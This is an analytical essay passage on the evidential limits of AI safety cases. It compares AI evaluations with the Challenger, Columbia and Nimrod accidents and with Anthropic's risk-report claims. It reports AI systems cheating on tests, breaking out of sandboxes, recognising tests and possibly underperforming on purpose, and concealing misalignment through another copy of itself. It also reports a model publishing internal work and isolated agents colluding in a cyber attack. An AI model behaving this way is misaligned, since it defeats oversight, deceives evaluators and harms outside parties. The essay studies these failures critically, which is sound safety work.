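But the figure of 80 per cent is itself a premise. Suppose there is an even chance that the search could not find the capability even if the model had it, perhaps because the exercises require the wrong skills or the testers don't know the technique that brings the capability out. The probability of missing a real danger is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean search is 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13 per cent.

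The natural response is to search again. The table shows how much this helps if a working search has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the danger each time, while a blind search misses it every time.

| Searches, all finding nothing | Probability of danger if the search certainly works | If there is a 20% chance that it is blind | If there is a 50% chance that it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
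| 1 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 4.8% | 11.1% |

Doubt about the search's sensitivity limits how far more testing of the same kind can lower the probability of danger. If *b* is the probability that the search is blind, the lower limit is *db* / (*db* + 1 − *d*). With an even chance of blindness, such testing can never make the developer more than 89 per cent confident that the model is safe, so under a 95 per cent standard the model stays undecided however long it continues. With a 20 per cent chance of blindness, endless testing gives the developer only as much confidence as a single search would if the developer were sure that it worked. To get the probability of danger down to 1 per cent, the developer would have to be about 96 per cent sure that the search isn't blind.

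As with a long run of passed tests, a clean result is also slight evidence that the search doesn't work. In the example with even odds, the probability that the search doesn't work rises from 50 to 54 per cent.

The developer can lower the floor by adding a second kind of search. If that search has its own, independent 50 per cent chance of being blind, the floor falls from 11.1 to 5.9 per cent. The developer can also try the original search on a model known to have the capability, a check that laboratory scientists call a positive control. If a working search would pass this check 80 per cent of the time and a blind one 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of blindness from 50 to 11 per cent and the floor from 11.1 to 2.7 per cent. The check helps only with causes of blindness that the two models share, so it would not help if the new model held back during tests and the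 other one didn't.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, thinks people should read AI safety evaluations as they would any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. For an inability argument, the testers measured how one model did on certain tasks when prompted in certain ways. That supports a claim about what the model can do only if the search was sensitive.

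### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that lets it work through a long task, or train it further on similar problems. Goemans and colleagues say these methods can improve a model's performance dramatically, and that under the most demanding standard, testers should continue as long as any known method would predictably produce a large improvement.

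They would accept less effort from testers when the attacker is unskilled, since that attacker wouldn't make the extra effort either. They find it harder to deal with a state that has private training data the testers can't get. Attackers who find a better way to use a model also have reasons to keep it secret. They therefore propose setting the pass mark conservatively, so that a model could improve somewhat in an attacker's hands and still not be dangerous. This is sensible, but it requires an estimate of how much improvement to allow for.

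Outsiders can't easily check how well companies do this work. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies mostly hide their elicitation and that the capabilities they report are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones. The criticism of secrecy is stronger than the estimate, because it is hard for a critic to know how large the gap is when the elicitation is hidden. A developer with the burden of proof has to show that its testers brought out the model's full ability, and it can't do that if nobody else may see their work.

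The scores also depend on details that have little to do with ability. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company found results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or reorder the answer choices.

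Anthropic's post is mainly about propensity, which is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Many of the weaknesses it describes would make a search miss a danger. Business Standard gives several examples:

- A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after a few follow-up questions, which a test with a single prompt would miss.
- An AI system that grades the answers may pass one because it contains a warning, although it also contains harmful information.
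- A model may have seen the test questions in training and recognise them.

Questions that are familiar to a model make it look safer in a test of its behaviour, but more able in a test of its capabilities. The second error is on the cautious side when the safety case argues that the model is unable to do something dangerous.

Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing a model that gives a bad answer at any point. It also recommends that developers check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty. These steps would raise sensitivity, but realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, so it went without the results of those tests.

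### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Anthropic measures this evaluation awareness in its Claude models with tools that read some of a model's internal states. An investigator uses these tools to examine each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test affected a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

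These rates are high, but some of the 43 per cent of tests may still be informative, because the choice that awareness affected may have had no bearing on the result. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is right, because readers can't correct a result for awareness unless they know how it changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs.

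In one test, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models had, so its lower rate may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests.

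Awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios, although its awareness rate was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, as it did in Anthropic's other transcripts, and that recognising it always prevented a breakout. The rate without awareness would then be 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4 per cent, still far below 21 per cent. But this correction assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any scenario. If it recognised exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise have broken out, there would be almost no breakouts in the test, however often the model broke out in real use.

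Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though they gave the wrong rates. Awareness can also inflate a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web-search test and obtained its answers.

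The worry for an inability argument is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. High rates of test recognition make that harder to assume, although a model would have to do more than recognise a test to fail it deliberately.

Developers aren't certain that their assessments would catch a hidden problem. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in the reliability of the assessments behind its conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. If "moderately confident" means 80 per cent, and the initial probability of a problem is 20 per cent, the floor is the 4.8 per cent in the table.

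### How cheating moved one result from 11 hours to 270

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a short horizon can't do long research projects by itself, so a short horizon supports an inability argument. Of the 228 tasks in METR's standard set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

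GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks it exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or find the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR interprets the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
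|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

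Counting cheating as failure is lenient in a safety case, where a low score is the reassuring result, although it would be strict if the developer wanted to advertise a high score. A model that cheats on a task might still have been able to complete it honestly. And if the feared harm is that a model breaks through restrictions to reach its goal, successful cheating is closer to a demonstration of the danger than to a failed test.

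METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did "not believe" that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research or had reached the highest level of self-improvement capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Taken literally, this means only that the model was not shown unsafe. METR probably meant something stronger, because it cited other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities as positive reasons for its conclusion.

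These reasons make the conclusion plausible, but they are a poor replacement for the failed measurement. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. The trend is a guide to how a typical new model will perform, and this model was being tested to find out whether it was typical. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had much firmer support for a similar conclusion. Its estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the upper end of the range was under six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end is 40 hours under the most reassuring way of counting.

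METR also took some comfort from the bad behaviour it saw. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI shared incidents that its monitoring had caught. METR inferred that more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have come to light too. This is some evidence that the checks can detect bad behaviour, just as an occasional failure shows that a software test can detect failures. But the evidence concerns faults that a model makes little effort to hide. In some of the incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

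METR says it might become *more* worried if future models behaved much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review didn't alter its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

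### "The developer cannot find issues"

Feakins and colleagues accuse AI developers of calling a system safe because they couldn't find problems with it. This criticism applies most clearly to inability arguments. They think the problem arises because AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release. In other industries, engineers identify hazards early, remove the ones they can, make the others less likely or less severe, and record the risk that remains. An AI developer could do the same by training a model in a way that limits the model's knowledge of weapons, or by considering the risks of a new design before building it.

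They also object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new types of cyber attack with evidence but no argument. The missing argument is important because it would have to show why noticing an attack after release makes it safe to release the model.

Developers discover a language model's abilities after training rather than writing them in line by line, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They therefore have no detailed specification from which to argue that a dangerous ability is absent, and much of the evidence has to come from tests. Goemans and colleagues add that companies were already relying on the argument that their models lacked dangerous abilities, often without saying so, and that writing it out lets critics see which premises it needs. To infer safety, they ask for evidence that the tasks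 were relevant and the elicitation thorough, in addition to the test score. Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind but don't claim it would be "sufficient or sound", even for near-term systems.

This explains why AI developers have to test, but it doesn't show that their tests are good enough. Design evidence could also help. In the arithmetic above, if careful choices in training lowered the initial probability of danger from 20 to 5 per cent, the floor with an even chance of blindness would fall from 11.1 to 2.6 per cent.

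The developer would still need a reason to believe the 5 per cent figure. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers can't completely remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, because there is too much of it. Among other examples of reducing a risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut scheming by models from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But those percentages also come from tests, so the same question about sensitivity applies. Design evidence is most useful where it doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. For instance, a record of which documents a developer left out of the training data is equally good evidence whether or not the model can recognise an evaluation.

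### What inability arguments can still support in 2026

In Transformer's early 2025 article, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about some dangers. By September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company therefore can't argue that the model is incapable of giving such help, and relies on safeguards instead.

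The same document still uses an inability argument for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts such work requires. Three weeks later, it reached a similar verdict on weapons for Claude Opus 5.5, because the model had several of the same weaknesses. On cyber attacks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, but this wording means only that the search found nothing.

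Mythos 5.2, released in November, stayed below the threshold for new weapons too, although it did better than its predecessors. Graders estimated that teams using it would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in which thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Goemans and colleagues fix the pass mark before the test. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, a developer can find a reason after each test why the new score is still low enough.

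The case for inability is weakest in AI research, where one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of its rate of progress. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation gave 2 or more. He concludes that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as reaching the threshold. The evidence doesn't show whether the model reached it, particularly as the estimate was for a different internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

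Other kinds of safety argument also use claims about what a model can't do. A developer that relies on monitoring has to assume that the model can't evade the monitors, and the first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Ordinary tests are least informative about covert capabilities, since a model that was good at concealment might also conceal that skill.

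A search that finds nothing also becomes less reassuring with each new generation of models, because the initial probability of danger goes up. If that probability rises from 20 to 50 per cent, a search with 80 per cent sensitivity that finds nothing leaves a 17 per cent chance of danger instead of 4.8 per cent. If there is also an even chance that the search cannot detect the danger at all, the remaining chance of danger is at least 33 per cent, however sensitive the search is otherwise.

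## Accidents in which "not shown unsafe" was taken for "safe"

Official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles and a British military aircraft describe people who mistook "not shown unsafe" for "safe", or made a very similar mistake, when lives were at stake. Two failures at OpenAI in 2026 involved similar reasoning about AI.

### Challenger, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints.

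The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers wanted to wait until the rings were at least that warm. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, argued that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to seal, and compared the difference to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". He couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

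NASA's managers objected strongly to the advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, came back and recommended launching. They still said that the cold was a concern and that the data were inconclusive.

Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that the shuttle was ready. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who presented the advice against launching and then changed his mind, gave the same account: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Both men spoke after the disaster, but Boisjoly had opposed the launch to the end and Lund had given way, so their agreement is good evidence that the burden of proof had shifted.

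This burden was also impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that a joint would fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of the six. The engineers needed to show only that the risk of failure was too high.

The launch relied on the claim that the joints would seal in the cold. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but these used a test device instead of a real joint. He knew of no test below 40°F that included the putty around the ring. Thiokol's managers also counted on a second ring behind the first, and on tests in which damaged rings had still sealed, though Mulloy said those tests took place at ordinary temperatures.

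NASA's main objection to the engineers' data was that temperature didn't seem to matter, since soot had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. Officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The objection had some basis, because the engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damage, and those flights alone show no clear link between temperature and damage. The link appears when the undamaged flights are included, as the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using records from 23 earlier launches.

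| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be only about 1 in 250. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because someone who has seen the results can draw the line between cold and warm flights where the contrast is greatest.

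Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and estimated that a launch at 31°F, the temperature on the day, had at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure. At 60°F the figure was 2 per cent. The exact figure for 31°F deserves little trust, because they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight and they already knew which part had failed and why. But no reasonable safety limit would allow a risk close to 13 per cent, and every flight record they used existed before the launch.

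Even without their analysis, the fair verdict that evening was "undecided", which would have stopped the launch under the rule Boisjoly and Lund were used to.

### Columbia, 2003

When Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven people on board died.

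The claim that foam was harmless had developed over two decades. NASA's original specification didn't allow the tank to shed any foam, but most flights shed some, and the shuttle always landed. Managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece came off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joins the shuttle. At the review before the next flight, the manager for the tank argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from this ramp. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called this rationale "seriously flawed" because managers relied on past success instead of engineering analysis.

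The 112 flights were also the wrong ones to count. Most of them give no evidence of what a large piece of foam from the ramp would do, because no such piece is known to have come off. By the method used for failure-free tests, three harmless losses are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance as high as 63 per cent that the next one will be dangerous. The Board later found that foam had come off the ramp six times before Columbia's last flight, and that NASA had missed two of these losses. Even six harmless losses leave an upper limit of 39 per cent.

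NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off that area. The Board put the rate of loss at about 10 per cent, based on seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough images. The safety office had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose any. It had also left out three earlier losses from the left ramp.

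The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the wing. A computer model predicted that the foam might have gone through the heat-resistant tiles and the wing's leading edge. The team assessing the damage discounted the prediction because the model usually overestimated damage, but the model was meant for much smaller pieces. The team agreed it needed images of the wing.

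Staff at NASA and one of its contractors made three requests for such images. A Department of Defense representative had begun looking for suitable equipment when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the effort stopped. Nobody took the images, although NASA accepted another offer of help a week later. It gave the work low priority because the management team had already concluded that there was no danger.

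The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been "in the unusual position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe". They had to prove danger to get the images they needed for that proof. There was little time to collect more data on the evening before Challenger's launch, but Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, and its managers could have reduced their uncertainty with little effort.

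Some of them believed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the wing was damaged, which would have made images pointless. The Board disagreed and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

On the evidence the managers had, the verdict was again "undecided". The Board went further and concluded, in a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine what the foam had done to the tiles and the wing. That may be right, but the Board had months to analyse the information and knew how the flight had ended. The engineers at the time thought they couldn't settle the question without a picture, but they needed much less evidence to justify asking for one.

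### Nimrod XV230, 2006

Unlike these two shuttle decisions, the loss of an RAF Nimrod involved a formal safety case. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer had spent four years on the safety case, which concluded that the aircraft was safe.

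In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. No one who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write it, and very few of them knew it existed.

The Haddon-Cave inquiry found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had dealt with properly. With so many hazards unresolved, the safety case could not show that the aircraft was safe. A careful reader of the hazard list would have known, without any statistics, that the work was unfinished.

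People accepted it because they already believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years. This record was some evidence of safety, since fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing a disaster like this one. But by 2006 the aircraft were older and harder to maintain, and the RAF had been using them heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The safety case should have supported the premise that the past was a good guide to the present.

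As is standard for safety cases, the burden of proof was formally on the people who wanted to fly the aircraft, but this made no difference because nobody with the power to reject the safety case asked whether it had met that burden. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

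Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. Hawkins cites this to support the view that safety cases are crucial when people use them well. A competent analysis would plausibly have found the hazard, since fuel next to a very hot pipe is an obvious fire risk. But to prevent the accident, the Ministry of Defence would also have had to act on the finding while it was cutting budgets and repeatedly extending the fleet's service life, and an inquiry can't observe whether the ministry would have done so.

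### OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The company let some staff use it after its usual pre-deployment tests. That decision relied on the false premise that the tests would reveal any serious misbehaviour.

This model often kept looking for a way round restrictions that tended to stop earlier models. In one case it followed the project's rules and published its work on a public website, although it had been told to share the work only inside the company. In another, each of its actions looked acceptable, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved. The existing tests had missed such failures, partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods. At most, they supported a claim about how the model behaved on short tasks.

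OpenAI had to prove the model safe only to itself, but it didn't treat the test results as sufficient for a wide release. It limited and monitored the model's use, noticed the failures as a result, and then paused access. Unlike in the three accidents, the company acted on a weak conclusion in a way that let it discover the conclusion was wrong with limited harm. It couldn't undo everything, because other people had seen and used the published work before OpenAI withdrew it.

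OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a system that monitors whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported some weeks later that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since.

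That is another "not shown unsafe" finding, though somewhat better supported than the first. The replays serve as a positive control for the monitoring. But they cover only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already noticed, and the original problem was of a kind that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. According to the dates in its later technical report, OpenAI found that same day that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. In August, METR reported that the agents had been undergoing a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack.

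This test relied on the claim that OpenAI could safely let models practise dangerous skills because they couldn't reach anything outside the test environment. The environment turned out not to be isolated. OpenAI already had a reason to doubt the isolation, because the long-running model had got past restrictions in its own environment weeks earlier. That failure meant the isolation needed fresh evidence, from tests against models at least as persistent. It didn't prove that the second failure would happen, since the two environments may have had different protections.

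For a week after the attack, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had not observed its agents attacking anyone. A company's statement that it has observed no problem is good evidence that there is none only if the company would have noticed one by then.

OpenAI's response partly reversed the burden of proof. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused work in its research systems that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed individual projects before allowing them to resume. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. An unresolved alert therefore stops the work, whereas NASA did not even photograph Columbia's wing to settle whether it was damaged.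 Staff will sometimes stop harmless work under this rule, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### Missing cases and hindsight

Investigators studied these cases because something went wrong, so the cases show how people can come to treat missing proof of danger as proof of safety, but not how often this leads to harm. Suppose managers approve 1,000 flights because nobody has shown them to be unsafe, and ten end in disaster. Investigators would find the same bad reasoning behind all ten and would probably never look at the other 990. Their reports would read much the same if managers had approved only 20 flights this way and ten had ended in disaster.

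The shuttle programme gives some idea of how often treating "not shown unsafe" as "safe" ends in an accident, because NASA also kept records of flights that ended well. In 1985 Mulloy placed a restriction on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. All six of those flights landed safely, as did the six that lost foam from the bipod ramp before Columbia's last flight. One accident after six safe flights in each case suggests a rate of very roughly one in seven, but stopping the count at the first accident tends to overstate the risk.

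A flight can also count as a success even though it came close to disaster. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, exposing its skin to the heat of re-entry. The shuttle landed safely, but the missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

Hindsight can make warning signs look clearer than they were. Five of the seven known losses from the bipod ramp were on Columbia flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at first thought NASA should have noticed this pattern. It then realised that the pattern probably resulted from differences in camera coverage. NASA had usable images of the ramp for 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30, so it was much more likely to see a loss on Columbia.

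Warnings also get less attention when no accident follows. In 1992 NASA's safety office was still worried about unexplained gouges in one of Atlantis's wing panels two days before the next shuttle flight. Managers cleared the flight, and it landed safely. During Columbia's last mission, some engineers were mainly worried that the foam had damaged a landing-gear door. The foam strike did cause the fatal damage, but to a different part of the shuttle.

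On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it couldn't assure a safe flight because ice on the launch pad might damage the heat-resistant tiles. NASA launched without that assurance. The accident had a different cause, but that doesn't show the warning was wrong, because the tiles matter most during re-entry and Challenger never reached it.

A single outcome is a poor test of a warning. If Dalal and colleagues' estimate of a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure is about right, Challenger would have survived a launch in that cold about seven times out of eight. The engineers who tried to stop the launch would then have seemed too cautious, although their evidence would have been the same.

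## How AI companies' published cases conclude

AI companies have begun to publish the evidence behind their reassurances about safety. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers the company's models as of 15 July. In one part, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic numbers the main claims in this argument from 1 to 8, which makes it fairly easy to trace what the conclusion depends on.

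Anthropic's own definition of misalignment is wider. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This applies even if nobody can observe the computation. A model can therefore be misaligned while everything it writes looks harmless, so good behaviour alone can't prove that it is aligned.

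### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for later ones. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). Bowman found that without monitoring, the models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so arguing that they were incapable of harm wasn't enough. He, Wagner and colleagues still concluded that the risk was very low. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and added a qualification for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

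| Date | Models | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its claims still supported "very low" for the dangers it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims.

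Anthropic thus reported being less confident in its argument as a higher level of risk. This is reasonable if the rating is meant to be an overall expectation, which has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues recommend. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found more danger or came to trust its argument less, and so can't tell whether better safeguards or better evidence is needed.

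Anthropic would also need a premise about how much risk is acceptable to conclude from "low" risk that its models are safe. It does discuss how much its models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose, and what benefits come from its work. These are reasons to accept a risk, but they don't reduce it.

### The eight claims

The table gives the claims in close to Anthropic's own wording. The last column sorts the support for each claim into positive grounds for safety and searches for problems that found none. This sorting is an interpretation, and some claims have both kinds of support.

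| | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | Search: models did badly in tests of concealment. |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Both: the misbehaviour seen so far was not catastrophic, and Anthropic found no sign of anything hidden behind it. |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Mostly search, with some experiments. |
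| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. | Mostly search, with less confidence than for Claim 3. |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated. | Positive: a model would have to try many times, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt. |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. | Mostly judgement. |
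| 7 | Threat modelling is sufficient. | Search: Anthropic could think of no other important route to catastrophe. |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | Positive: a hidden flaw is hard to plant, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears in a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss them. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, or copying itself out of the company.

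Claims 1 to 6 fit together in a calculation. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total is the sum over the three kinds, plus the contributions from pathways outside the list (Claim 7) and from deliberate engineering (Claim 8). thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition, so it is useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. He also notes that Claim 8 rates one part of the total as "low", so the total couldn't have been "very low".

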